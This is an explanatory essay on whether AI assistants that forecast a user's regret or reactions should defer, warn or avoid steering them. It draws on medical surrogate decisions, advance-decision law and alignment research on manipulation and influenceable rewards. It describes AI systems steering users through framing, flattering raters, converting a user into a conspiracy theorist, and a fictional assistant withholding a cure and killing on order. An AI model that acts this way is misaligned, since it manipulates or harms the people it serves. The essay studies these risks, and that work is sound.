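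Whoever interprets his wishes may also have something to gain. The Convention, as reproduced by the International Disability Alliance, requires safeguards "free of conflict of interest and undue influence". An assistant whose maker earned a commission from care homes would fail that requirement, even if it were very accurate.

### What would she have wanted?

Every day, doctors treat patients who cannot say what they want. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. The usual framework has three steps. Doctors follow the patient's written instructions if there are any. If there are none, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, makes the decision the patient would have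 made, which is called *substituted judgment*. If nobody knows enough to do that, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

Relatives are not very good at substituted judgment. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of it, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and asked which treatments they would want. The researchers then asked each surrogate to predict the answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better, and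 discussing treatment beforehand didn't significantly help.

Surrogates misjudge patients' wishes partly because they consult their own. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves would. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates' judgments reflected what the surrogates wanted for the patient rather than what the patient wanted.

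The 68% figure shares a weakness with most research on predicting preferences, which is that predictions are scored against what people say they would want. The patients were in a clinic, imagining a coma. Nobody knows how many would have given the same answer once they were in one, because they could not be asked then.

### A formula at the bedside

In 2014, the bioethicists Rid and Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* to help surrogates. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, then analyze how their answers vary with characteristics such as age and religion. When a patient arrived unconscious, the predictor would estimate what someone like her would choose.

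Suppose that 80 of every 100 people like the patient would refuse a breathing machine after a severe stroke. A predictor that always answers "refuse" will be right about 80 of the 100, while relatives of average accuracy will be right about 68. But the predictor will be wrong about all 20 people who want the machine. If the relatives are equally accurate about both groups, they will be right about 13 or 14 of those 20.

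A doctor could also combine the two sources. Say the predictor gives an 80% chance that the patient would refuse, and her son says she would want the machine. If his errors are unrelated to the predictor's, the chance that she would want it is

(0.20 × 0.68) / (0.20 × 0.68 + 0.80 × 0.32) ≈ 35%

So she would probably still refuse, though the son's report has raised the chance that she wouldn't from 20% to 35%. If he can say that she watched her own mother recover on such a machine and talked about it for years, it deserves more weight than an average relative's report.

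Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version that would use a language model trained on material about the particular patient, such as her messages, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, instead of relying on her demographic group. This ought to help most with the 20 patients whom the group average gets wrong. Research on digital twins gives some reason for caution. The twins did much better on questions close to the information they had, and few people discuss treatments such as breathing machines in their emails.

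Critics object that such a prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy. If it is based on a woman being 81 and Lutheran, then her age and church have replaced her reasons for accepting or refusing treatment. Defenders can reply that she can't give her reasons now, and that her son is guessing too, perhaps from what he would want himself. If she cared about getting the treatment she would have chosen, the more accurate guess serves her better. The personalized version answers more of the objection because it at least draws on what she wrote and did.

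Even so, Enoch's point that hypothetical consent is not consent applies here, although it also applies to the son. A more practical objection is that some patients would rather have their son decide, even if he is more likely than the predictor to get it wrong. A mother might want her son to have a say in how she dies, or not want him to live with having been overruled by a machine. Doctors can ask patients in advance who they want to decide. Rid and Wendler's proposal leaves room for that preference, since they meant the predictor to help surrogates, not replace them.

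None of this gives a predictor authority over a patient who is awake. If she has just signed the consent form for an operation, a model's prediction that she would refuse it, even with 92% confidence, does not entitle the staff to cancel it.

### Is this only because predictions were poor?

In all these fields, decision-makers commonly rely on predictions of what a person wants when the person can't speak or hasn't spoken on the point, but rarely when a capable person has given an answer. Legislatures sometimes overrule capable adults, as with seat belt laws, but they do it openly and by general rules.

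Law and medicine seem to have reasons for this pattern other than the difficulty of predicting people. If that difficulty were the only reason, the pattern would give a superhuman assistant little reason to defer. But clients decide whether to settle, even though lawyers have long been better than most of them at predicting trials. Under substituted judgment, hospitals rely on relatives to say what a patient would want, even though relatives are wrong a third of the time. If accuracy were all that mattered, hospitals would have had a strong reason to look for something better.

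Both examples differ somewhat from Ana's case. The lawyer knows more about juries than the client does, but doesn't claim to know more about how the client will feel after settling. The people who wrote these rules had no reason to plan for a helper who claimed to know that better. The rules are good evidence that people value making the final decision even when an expert knows better, but weaker evidence of how much future happiness they would give up for it.

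### When the patient contradicts herself

The pattern is hardest to apply when a capable person has stated a wish and later, no longer capable, seems to want something else. In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make an *advance decision* to refuse a particular treatment, but not to demand one. Under the section reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s26*, an advance decision that is valid and covers the situation has the same effect as a refusal made at the time by someone with capacity.

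Judges look for what the person meant even when there is a written advance decision. The barrister Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, describes a man known as XB who had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. He had others record his wish to stop life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. They used a form from the internet, and someone entered a date in its "valid until" box. By the time the case reached court, XB seemed unable to communicate, and the hearing ended the day before that date. The judge found that a professional had entered the date without discussing it with XB, so the decision had no time limit.

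XB hadn't contradicted himself. But suppose a woman refuses a life-saving treatment in writing, loses capacity, and then begs for it. Under section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance decision stops being valid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it still being their fixed decision. Ruck Keene sets out a narrow reading that counts only what the person did before losing capacity. Doctors would then have to let her die while she pleaded for treatment, because she would no longer have the authority to withdraw her refusal.

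The courts have mostly taken the opposite view. In a 2021 case, *Re PW*, the judge held that words and actions after the loss of capacity can also count, but that a court should not strain to find an inconsistency. In an earlier case, another judge thought that a patient's brief and occasional statements that she would accept treatment would not have been enough. So a person who can no longer make the decision may still be able to undo one she made earlier. If she does, doctors again decide by her best interests, and a judge has said that they must then consider what she loses when her earlier decision no longer applies.

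A forecast of what the person would have decided can also defeat an advance decision. The decision doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen, such as a new drug, that the person didn't anticipate and that would have changed their mind. This resembles the rule that ends an agent's authority after the fire on the coast. Someone could argue that the woman's pleading is such a circumstance, since she might never have refused the treatment if she had known she would beg for it. Ruck Keene thinks this argument comes "perilously close" to replacing her autonomy with paternalism. A superhuman predictor would make the argument much easier to use, because it could find unanticipated circumstances for almost any old document and confidently predict what difference they would have made.

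Ruck Keene concludes that patients can't prevent this by writing "ignore anything I say later", because such an instruction conflicts with section 25 and doesn't bind anyone. The UN committee would give an advance directive more force, since it wants people to decide for themselves when their directive takes effect and ends, without any test of capacity.

Ana's January instruction to hold any house sale for a month is easier to deal with. She still has capacity when she cancels it on Monday, and under the English rules a person with capacity can withdraw even a written refusal of treatment orally. Under the American rules, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever the two of them agreed earlier. Irrevocable powers are an exception, but they mainly protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's claim on a house, and Ana can't use one to protect herself from her own change of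 mind.

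## Can an assistant avoid steering a person whose reactions it can predict?

Lawyers have to explain the options to a capable client and then let the client decide. Ana's assistant could follow that rule exactly and still determine what she does, because it has to choose how to explain the options and can predict how she will react to each explanation.

The assistant is about to tell Ana what it has found. It predicts that she would stay where she is if it opened with the flood records for the house on the coast, sell if it opened with how close that house is to her sister, and ask for a week to think if it set out the arguments in a side-by-side table. All three versions contain the same true facts.

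Although the table looks neutral, a week of thinking would probably lose Ana the buyer, because the offer expires on Friday. Saying nothing also has a predictable result, because the assistant would then sell as ordered. Whatever it does, it knows what Ana will decide and that she would have decided something else if it had spoken differently. Deferring to her stated view doesn't avoid this, because her view on Tuesday will depend on what the assistant told her on Monday.

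Real forecasts would be less certain. Suppose the probability that Ana sells is 85% if she hears about her sister first and 25% if she hears about the floods first. The choice of opening then changes the probability by 60 percentage points. If she had already made up her mind, the figures should be closer to 96% and 93%, and the order would hardly matter. The problem is therefore worst for people who haven't made up their minds. A better forecaster has more power over them because it can predict which opening will work on each person.

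### How much does the presentation matter?

Presentation can matter a lot even when nobody tailors it. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) describe what Madrian and Shea found when an American employer changed how staff joined its retirement savings plan. New employees had the same options before and after the change, but initial enrollment rose from 49% when they had to fill in a form to join to 86% when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out.

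An assistant can also adapt what it says to one person. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 held short debates with people. When it had demographic information about them, its odds of increasing their agreement were 81.7% higher than a human opponent's. If a human opponent would have increased the agreement of half of the people, GPT-4 would have done so for about 65%.

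In their own experiment, Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile, with the newer model GPT-5. The researchers told the model which side to argue and whether to seem extroverted or introverted. Participants rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality made little or no difference. These ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind, and people may call an argument persuasive because they already agreed with it. But the ratings suggest that Ana would trust an assistant more if it began by agreeing with her, which would help it steer her toward a different view later.

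### The valet and the will

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting a few unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or first ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose pictures relevant to that.

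In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or the billionaire might be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but remember his prime wrongly. The valet would then have to choose between serving the wishes he has now, the wishes he had in his prime, and the wishes he mistakenly thinks he had.

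It would be easy enough to forbid threats, tricks and slanted information. Armstrong thinks such a list is pointless if an AI can bring anyone to the same conclusion through a pleasant one-hour conversation. He concludes that the AI has to judge its influence by where the person ends up, compared with some ideal version of where they should have ended up. To do that it must work out most of what the person truly values. (He adds that corrigibility would then have little left to do.)

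This applies to Ana's three openings, since no list of forbidden tricks would rule any of them out. But Armstrong's requirement may be impossible to meet in her case, because she may not yet have a true preference between the coast and home. If her preference forms partly during the conversation, the assistant could learn from a perfect model of her only that one conversation would lead her to prefer the coast and another would lead her to prefer home.

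Armstrong allows that the AI could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes. For Ana, that range might include staying, selling and waiting, but not buying a house without knowing that it floods. The assistant would then know which outcomes to avoid, but it would still have to choose among the three acceptable ones.

### What are you trying to achieve?

Christiano replied in the comments that people should look at what the AI is trying to do. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would. If it gave a misleading answer, he could ask related questions until he noticed an inconsistency. An AI could get through this questioning only by telling an elaborate set of lies, and he thinks there are no borderline cases between that and honest help.

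The test would catch an assistant that opened with the flood records in order to keep Ana at home, because it would have to admit that aim or lie. It works less well when the honest answer sounds innocent. Armstrong suggested the valet could say he was trying to let the billionaire write his will as well as he could, which "wouldn't even be a lie". Ana's assistant could similarly say that it starts with the most expensive risk, while knowing that this order will make her stay.

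The researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI with no hidden aim could pass the test and still mislead someone. In his example, the AI openly tells Christiano that he should probably value something he doesn't, and offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and explains them as clearly as it can, which makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask as many questions as he liked, get an honest answer to each, and end up persuaded of something false.

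Ana's assistant could easily have a similar bias. If it learned from people who, like Grossmann's participants, lean toward safety when choosing for others, it might sincerely treat the flood records as the most important fact in every coastal move.

Wei Dai also asked whether the AI should answer to the person as they were before the conversation or as they are now. Christiano chose the current person. But if the assistant talks Ana into staying, the current Ana thinks it was right to do so, and her view gives the assistant no reason to return to what she wanted on Monday. Wei Dai worried that small errors could build up this way into large changes in people's values, particularly when people have only a vague idea of how they want to be influenced.

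Christiano accepted that this could happen. His aim is an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and he doesn't expect it to prevent every moral mistake. He pointed out that changes in work, schooling and religion have also altered people's values over the last few centuries without anyone endorsing the result. The comparison is fair for society as a whole, but it leaves out the assistant's ability to predict which sentence would make Ana sell her house.

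Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also thought that motives were what mattered. An AI helping the billionaire choose a charity could reasonably draw his attention to administrative costs because it had noticed that he was frugal, but not because charities with low costs were easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, Shah wrote, the AI would mention all the options that it thought might convince the billionaire, then ask which method of persuasion he would endorse.

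The assistant could do this with Ana: "I can start with the flood records, with your sister, or with a table. Which would you like?" The assistant could still steer her choice of opening through the order and wording of this question, but the effect on her decision is probably smaller than that of ordering the facts itself. If reordering the options changes her chance of selling by 5 percentage points and reordering the facts changes it by 60, asking her removes most of the assistant's power to steer her.

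### What if she knows the prediction?

It seems dishonest for the assistant to hide from Ana what it expects each opening to do. But people may choose differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice, as *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) found in four experiments with 1,305 participants.

The researchers used a version of *Newcomb's paradox*, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always held $1. They told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in box B if it predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were fixed before participants chose, taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking only box B.

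In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar by taking only box B. When a random wheel filled the box instead, 26 of 100 did. In the second study, with 601 people, 45% gave up the dollar when the system was simply labeled an AI, 42% when they had chatted with it, and 15.3% in the random versions. Across the two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), even though it never predicted anything.

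Someone who thinks the AI can predict their choice well might reasonably take only box B, since choosing it would be a sign that the AI had filled it. But participants in the second study thought on average that the AI was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, a person who reasons this way should expect 0.62 × $1 + 0.38 × $4 = $2.14 from both boxes and 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from box B alone. Box B alone would look better only if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. So people's average belief in its accuracy doesn't seem to explain the result, and those who took one box rated its accuracy about the same as those who took both.

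The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. The third study described three everyday situations, including a job interview, to 303 people. They chose the equivalent of box B alone in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, in 36.6% when a human expert had, and in 10.6% when nobody had. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. In one group, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, and 30.6% of them still took only box B in the last round, after seeing that prediction four times.

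These experiments show that a prediction can affect a choice even without an argument or recommendation, so the assistant can't treat "I expect you to stay" as neutral information. Warning Ana that it expects her to regret a choice is also influence. The experiments don't show that she would go along with a forecast about her, because participants didn't know the prediction when they chose. The prediction also determined how much money was in the box, whereas the assistant's expectation that Ana will buy the house on the coast doesn't change the risk of flooding.

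Announcing forecasts could give the assistant another way to pick the outcome. Suppose Ana would stay if it said "I expect you to stay" and sell if it said "I expect you to sell." Either forecast would come true, so requiring accuracy wouldn't settle which one to announce. The assistant might do better to describe the three openings without forecasting her reactions, and to give the forecasts if she asks.

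### The cafeteria manager's excuse

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about cafeterias. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange it to make her customers better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. They think hardly anyone would defend the last two. Making people choose explicitly wouldn't solve her problem, because many would rather not have to choose, and forcing them to is also a design decision. Sunstein makes the same point about websites ("No website lacks a design") in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*.

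Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, conclude that in such circumstances "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". That goes too far. The director can't avoid influencing her customers, but she doesn't have to do it for their own good. She could, for example, arrange the food to maximize profit.

Critics also object that unintended influence differs morally from influence that someone chose for its result. If the cook puts the cake by the till because the fridge socket is there, customers may eat more cake, but nobody has imposed their will on them. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, accept that circumstances always influence people, but argue that anyone who intervenes on purpose takes on responsibilities that Thaler and Sunstein don't adequately address. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping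 People’s Choices*, considers the same objection and rejects it.

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) give the reply that matters most for Ana. They compare two cafeteria managers. Bill knows the effect of only one arrangement of the food, so he can avoid steering his customers by not using it. Carolyn can reliably predict the effect of every arrangement, including a random one and the current one, so even if she changes nothing, she knows what people will eat as a result. They conclude that it makes little moral difference whether she rearranges the food or leaves it alone, or whether she intends the effect or merely foresees it.

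An assistant with superhuman forecasts is in Carolyn's position. It knows how its opening will affect Ana, so it can't excuse that opening by saying it always starts that way. But Ivanković and Moles say their argument doesn't favor any particular goal. The assistant therefore can't use the argument to justify choosing the opening that leads to the outcome it likes best.

Their conclusion about intention seems too hasty, at least for an assistant that talks to one person for years. Suppose each of 100 conversations moves Ana one step toward either caution or adventure. If the assistant always picks the opening that favors caution, she ends up 100 steps from where she began. If it picks openings for clarity, and these push her in either direction at random, she will typically end up about 10 steps away (the square root of 100). Armstrong hoped for something similar from his partial remedies,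 which he thought could at best turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk. An assistant with the kind of bias Wei Dai described would still push her mostly one way, even without intending to.

An assistant can't avoid influencing Ana, but it can avoid choosing its words to produce a particular decision. Developers could test whether an assistant steers people by simulating pairs who have the same facts and questions but opposite reactions. If it opens with the floods for someone they would keep at home, and with the sister for someone the floods would encourage to go, it is choosing its opening based on the decision it will produce.

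### Fixed and random openings

A developer could require the same format for every house sale, such as risks first, then benefits, then anything the owner can't undo. Ana would hear about the floods first and stay, but the developer would have chosen that opening for everyone, instead of the assistant choosing it for her. The developer would probably know the format's average effect, and so would be in Carolyn's position. People could at least read a published format and complain about it. The assistant would still decide which risks to include and how fully to describe them, and that may be enough to steer her.

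Choosing the opening at random hardly respects Ana's judgment. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to open with the floods or the sister, it has no control over which one comes up, but the toss then determines whether Ana sells her home.

Varying the order is more useful as a check. The assistant could start with the floods on Monday and with her sister on Wednesday. If Ana gives the same answer both times, the order probably didn't matter much. If she changes her mind, the assistant can tell her that her answer seems to depend on what she hears first, and she may want to visit the house before Friday. The second conversation wouldn't be a clean test, because she would remember the first.

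### Ignoring the route through Ana's mind

Another approach is to train the assistant so that it gains nothing by changing what people think. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. They propose scoring each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

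score of an opening = value of its results if Ana's views were what the default opening would have made them

In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the higher score. Under the new objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

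Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on simulated recommendation systems whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes shifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm.

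Ana's decision isn't stable, because any of the three openings would change it. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to prefer the opening that keeps her at home, but it might choose that one because it was the shortest, and she would still stay.

The method can also leave the assistant with no reason to tell Ana something important. Showing her a flood map helps her only by changing what she believes, so an objective that ignores every effect of changing her views gives no value to showing it. Designers could protect her values and let the assistant change her beliefs about facts, but the map might change both by making her more frightened of risk in general.

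### Ana without the assistant

The designers could instead use as the standard what Ana would have thought if the assistant didn't exist. But then she would have talked to her estate agent, who earns a commission and would have told her about the sea view first. She would also still believe that the house doesn't flood. This standard therefore excludes the assistant's influence but keeps everyone else's. And once she has used an assistant for ten years, nobody can say with much confidence what she would be like without it.

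Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared this standard with seven others in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They built a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change and the AI can change them. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate that at −100, but once converted he would rate each further conspiracy theory at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive after three steps (−100 + 100 + 100), so the AI converts him.

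| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's view at the start | The AI may lock in views they would have outgrown, or pursue an ambition that makes them miserable |
| The views they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
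| Their view at each moment, but only if the AI leaves their views to develop as they would have without it | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| Their view of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of views chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every view the person could come to hold, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

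Carroll and colleagues found that every objective either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers assumed that the AI already knew exactly what people's preferences were and how they would change, so more accurate forecasts would not solve the problem.

They also suggest that the usual way of training language models resembles the second row. People compare the model's answers after reading them, so the model can do better in the comparison by flattering its readers or sounding authoritative. An assistant trained on Ana's ratings after each conversation would have a similar incentive to leave her pleased with whatever it had talked her into.

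The objective in the last row is the most cautious, and it gives a sensible answer about some of what the assistant might tell Ana. Both the Ana who stays and the Ana who moves would presumably want to know about the flooding before buying that house. But they would disagree about which opening the assistant should use, since each would favor the one that led to her own life. The objective therefore supports telling her about the floods at some point before she buys, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should say first.

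### Choosing the method in advance

Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to represent what people want to happen to their own preferences, but Ana could tell the assistant what she wants. In January, before there was any offer, she might have said, "When I'm about to do something big, give me the best case against it first, then ask me again two days later." On Monday the assistant would open with the floods, knowing that she would probably stay. But she would have chosen this method herself, before either of them knew which way it would push her on this sale.

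That is a better answer than a coin flip or a developer's format, and it fits the "consented guidance" that Laukkonen and colleagues favor. Ana can also change the method on Monday if she doesn't like it. The method has gaps, because the assistant still has to decide what the best case against moving is. The assistant may also have influenced the January conversation, although it would have been harder then to aim at a particular result.

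The assistant should therefore offer methods early and in general terms, before it has made a prediction about the decision they will apply to. Even so, many people will never choose one, and if they behave like the employees in the retirement plan, most will keep the developer's default.

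## Should an assistant say that it expects regret before it complies?

If most people keep the developer's default, the developer has to decide what an assistant should do when it expects a person to regret an instruction and the person has never said how to handle such cases. One option is for the assistant to tell the person that it expects regret and why, check that they have understood, and then do what they say.

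Raising the concern with Ana might take two minutes. On Monday the assistant tells her, "I can accept the offer now, but I think you'll probably wish you had stayed, mainly because nearly everyone you see in an ordinary week lives within a mile of you. Do you still want to sell?" Ana says she has thought about that and wants to go, so the assistant accepts the offer on the house.

### Cora tells Prince anyway

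Max Harms, who wants developers to build AI around corrigibility alone, has written dozens of very short stories about an assistant called Cora and her principal, Prince. In one, Cora has built a factory for Prince and notices a toxic byproduct piling up. She suspects he will order her to ignore it, but she tells him about it anyway, explains the options and what she expects from each, and leaves the decision to him.

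In another story, Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which Cora thinks is bad for him. She doesn't expect talking to him to help. She could drug him instead, and she predicts that he would later believe the change was for the better. That approval would be real, but she doesn't treat it as permission, so she picks a good moment and explains her concerns. Prince refuses, as she predicted, and asks her to be even more wary of changing his values without his consent.

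Harms designed Cora to care only about whether Prince can correct her, though, so she doesn't warn him out of kindness. His stories show what goes wrong as a result. Cora finds a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and doesn't mention it, because it won't make money and she doesn't care about sick people. When Prince orders her to kill a burglar, she suggests disabling him instead, then kills him when Prince insists. An obedient assistant will comply after giving a warning, but it may have no reason to give one. Ana's assistant needs a reason to mention a lonely winter, and it needs limits on what it will do for her.

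### What the developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 29, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), gives the example of a person who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and "help the user reflect", but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also writes that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

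Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar position. In its bug-fix example, the model states its concerns and then complies.

The documents differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an account of good character. He regrets that OpenAI's revision dropped its section on loving humanity, though OpenAI did make care one of its five values. Newsroom America reports that care means attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects, and that the value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Warning Ana about a lonely winter serves both values, provided she still gets to choose.

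Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case because the person can still send it in an hour. Ana's case is harder because her buyer will be gone after Friday. The assistant has to decide how likely regret must be before it speaks, how to word the forecast, and whether to raise the matter again on Wednesday.

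### When is a warning worth the interruption?

An assistant that mentioned every possible regret would be unbearable. A simple rule is to speak when

chance of regret × loss × chance that the warning helps > cost of interrupting

Suppose an interruption does the person 5 points of harm, on a scale where a bad lunch does 2 and a badly mistaken house sale does 1,000.

| Decision | Chance of regret | Loss | Chance that the warning helps | Value of speaking |
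|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| An angry email | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 20 |
| A typical house sale | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Ana's house sale | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 160 |

The assistant should therefore speak up about the email and both houses, and let people eat what they like.

But small losses can add up. In one of Harms's stories, Prince gradually stops exercising because Cora does all the physical work. Each job is too trivial for her to comment on, so she doesn't mention the pattern until he is already less happy and less healthy. By the rule above, a warning about one lunch is worth only 0.12 points, but one conversation that could change 250 lunches is worth 30. The assistant should have that conversation once, at a time other than lunch.

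A warning can also talk people out of good choices. Of every 100 people with a 30% chance of regretting a house sale, 70 would be glad they sold. If the warning stops one in ten of those 70 from selling, and each loses 1,000 points as a result, the average loss across all 100 is 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70 points, which is more than the 60 points the warning gains. The assistant would still do better to tell people that seven in ten in their position are glad they sold than to keep quiet. If it kept quiet, it would be hiding its forecast because it predicted they would handle the news badly, which isn't much better than hiding the buyer's email.

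The most awkward part of the rule is its reliance on the chance that the warning helps. If the assistant is certain that Ana will sell no matter what it says, that chance is zero, and under the rule it should not warn her. She would then sell without having heard the forecast, so her choice would not be settled.

Cora instead decides whether to warn Prince by considering whether he already knows what she would tell him, not whether it would change his mind. When he orders her into a coma from which she may never wake, she briefly considers warning him but decides not to, because she is highly confident that he already understands. She does tell him about the toxic waste, even though she expects him to ignore it.

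For big decisions, Ana's assistant could make the same calculation, but use the chance that the warning is news to her instead of the chance that it helps. If there is a 50% chance that Ana hasn't thought about being lonely, warning her is worth 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 400 points. If she has spent the spring telling her friends how much she will miss them, the chance is close to zero and the assistant can sell the house without warning her.

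### Should it give a number?

"You'll probably regret this" could mean a 55% or a 95% chance, and Ana might reasonably sell at the lower figure but hesitate at the higher. The assistant should also tell her how likely she is to regret staying, and giving both chances as numbers lets her compare them.

But numbers can make a guess sound like a measurement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs. The most common cause was the model agreeing too readily with what users already thought. The next was "false precision", meaning exact-sounding answers about things nobody could know. In some conversations about dating, the model gave probabilities and told users to wait three to four hours before replying.

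The assistant should give a number only if it has a record to support it. Suppose it has told 1,000 people that they had an 80% chance of regretting a house sale, all of them sold, and 600 regretted it. It should now say 60% to people like them. If it has records of only a dozen people like Ana, it should tell her that along with the number.

Warnings make this record harder to interpret. Suppose 80 of every 100 people would regret selling, and the warning persuades 20 to stay, 19 of whom would have regretted selling. Of the 80 who still sell, 61 will regret it, or about 76%. The assistant's 80% estimate was right for the people it warned, but a developer who checked only those who sold would think it was slightly overconfident.

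The reason for the forecast is often more useful to Ana than the number. She can't do much with "80%", but if the assistant says she will miss seeing people during the week, she can disagree or look for a house near the station.

Some people may not want to hear a forecast. When Cora finds strong evidence that Prince's god doesn't exist, she worries that the news could make him depressed, so she first asks him in general terms how she should handle discoveries like that. Ana's assistant could similarly say, "I have a forecast of how people in your position feel after a year. Do you want it?" Making that offer is enough, even if she declines.

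### How to tell whether she has understood

Ana could tick a box marked "I understand" without understanding the concern, so the assistant could instead ask her to put it in her own words. "You think I'll be lonely because my friends are all here, and I think you're wrong" is a good answer, because the assistant is checking whether she understands the forecast, not whether she accepts it.

The check should get more thorough as the stakes rise. Ana's "yes" is enough for a takeaway order. In one story, Prince orders Cora to sacrifice him to save five other people, and she repeatedly checks that he understands and is thinking clearly before she obeys.

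### How often should it repeat itself?

If an assistant applied the speaking rule to each warning separately, it would nag. Suppose the first warning has a 20% chance of changing Ana's mind, the second 5% and the third 1%. The third is still worth 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 8 points, more than the 5 points a warning takes away, so the assistant would give it. But if Ana gives in at the third warning, she has probably learned nothing since the first and is just tired of the argument. The assistant should return to the subject only if it has something new to tell her, such as a survey result, or if something she says shows that she misunderstood.

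People also stop reading warnings when they get too many. Xu and colleagues describe how this happened with privacy notices, which users often skip, and note that so many consent requests can leave people resigned to giving up control of their data. An assistant should count this effect as part of the harm of interrupting. If a pointless warning about lunch lowers the chance that Ana listens to the one about her house from 20% to 19%, she loses an expected 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 8 points, which is more than the annoyance of the interruption itself.

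A company may still prefer too many warnings to too few, because it can point to them when a customer complains. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That goal is normal for a company, but a warning written to defend against a lawsuit will probably be long and vague, and Ana will skip it.

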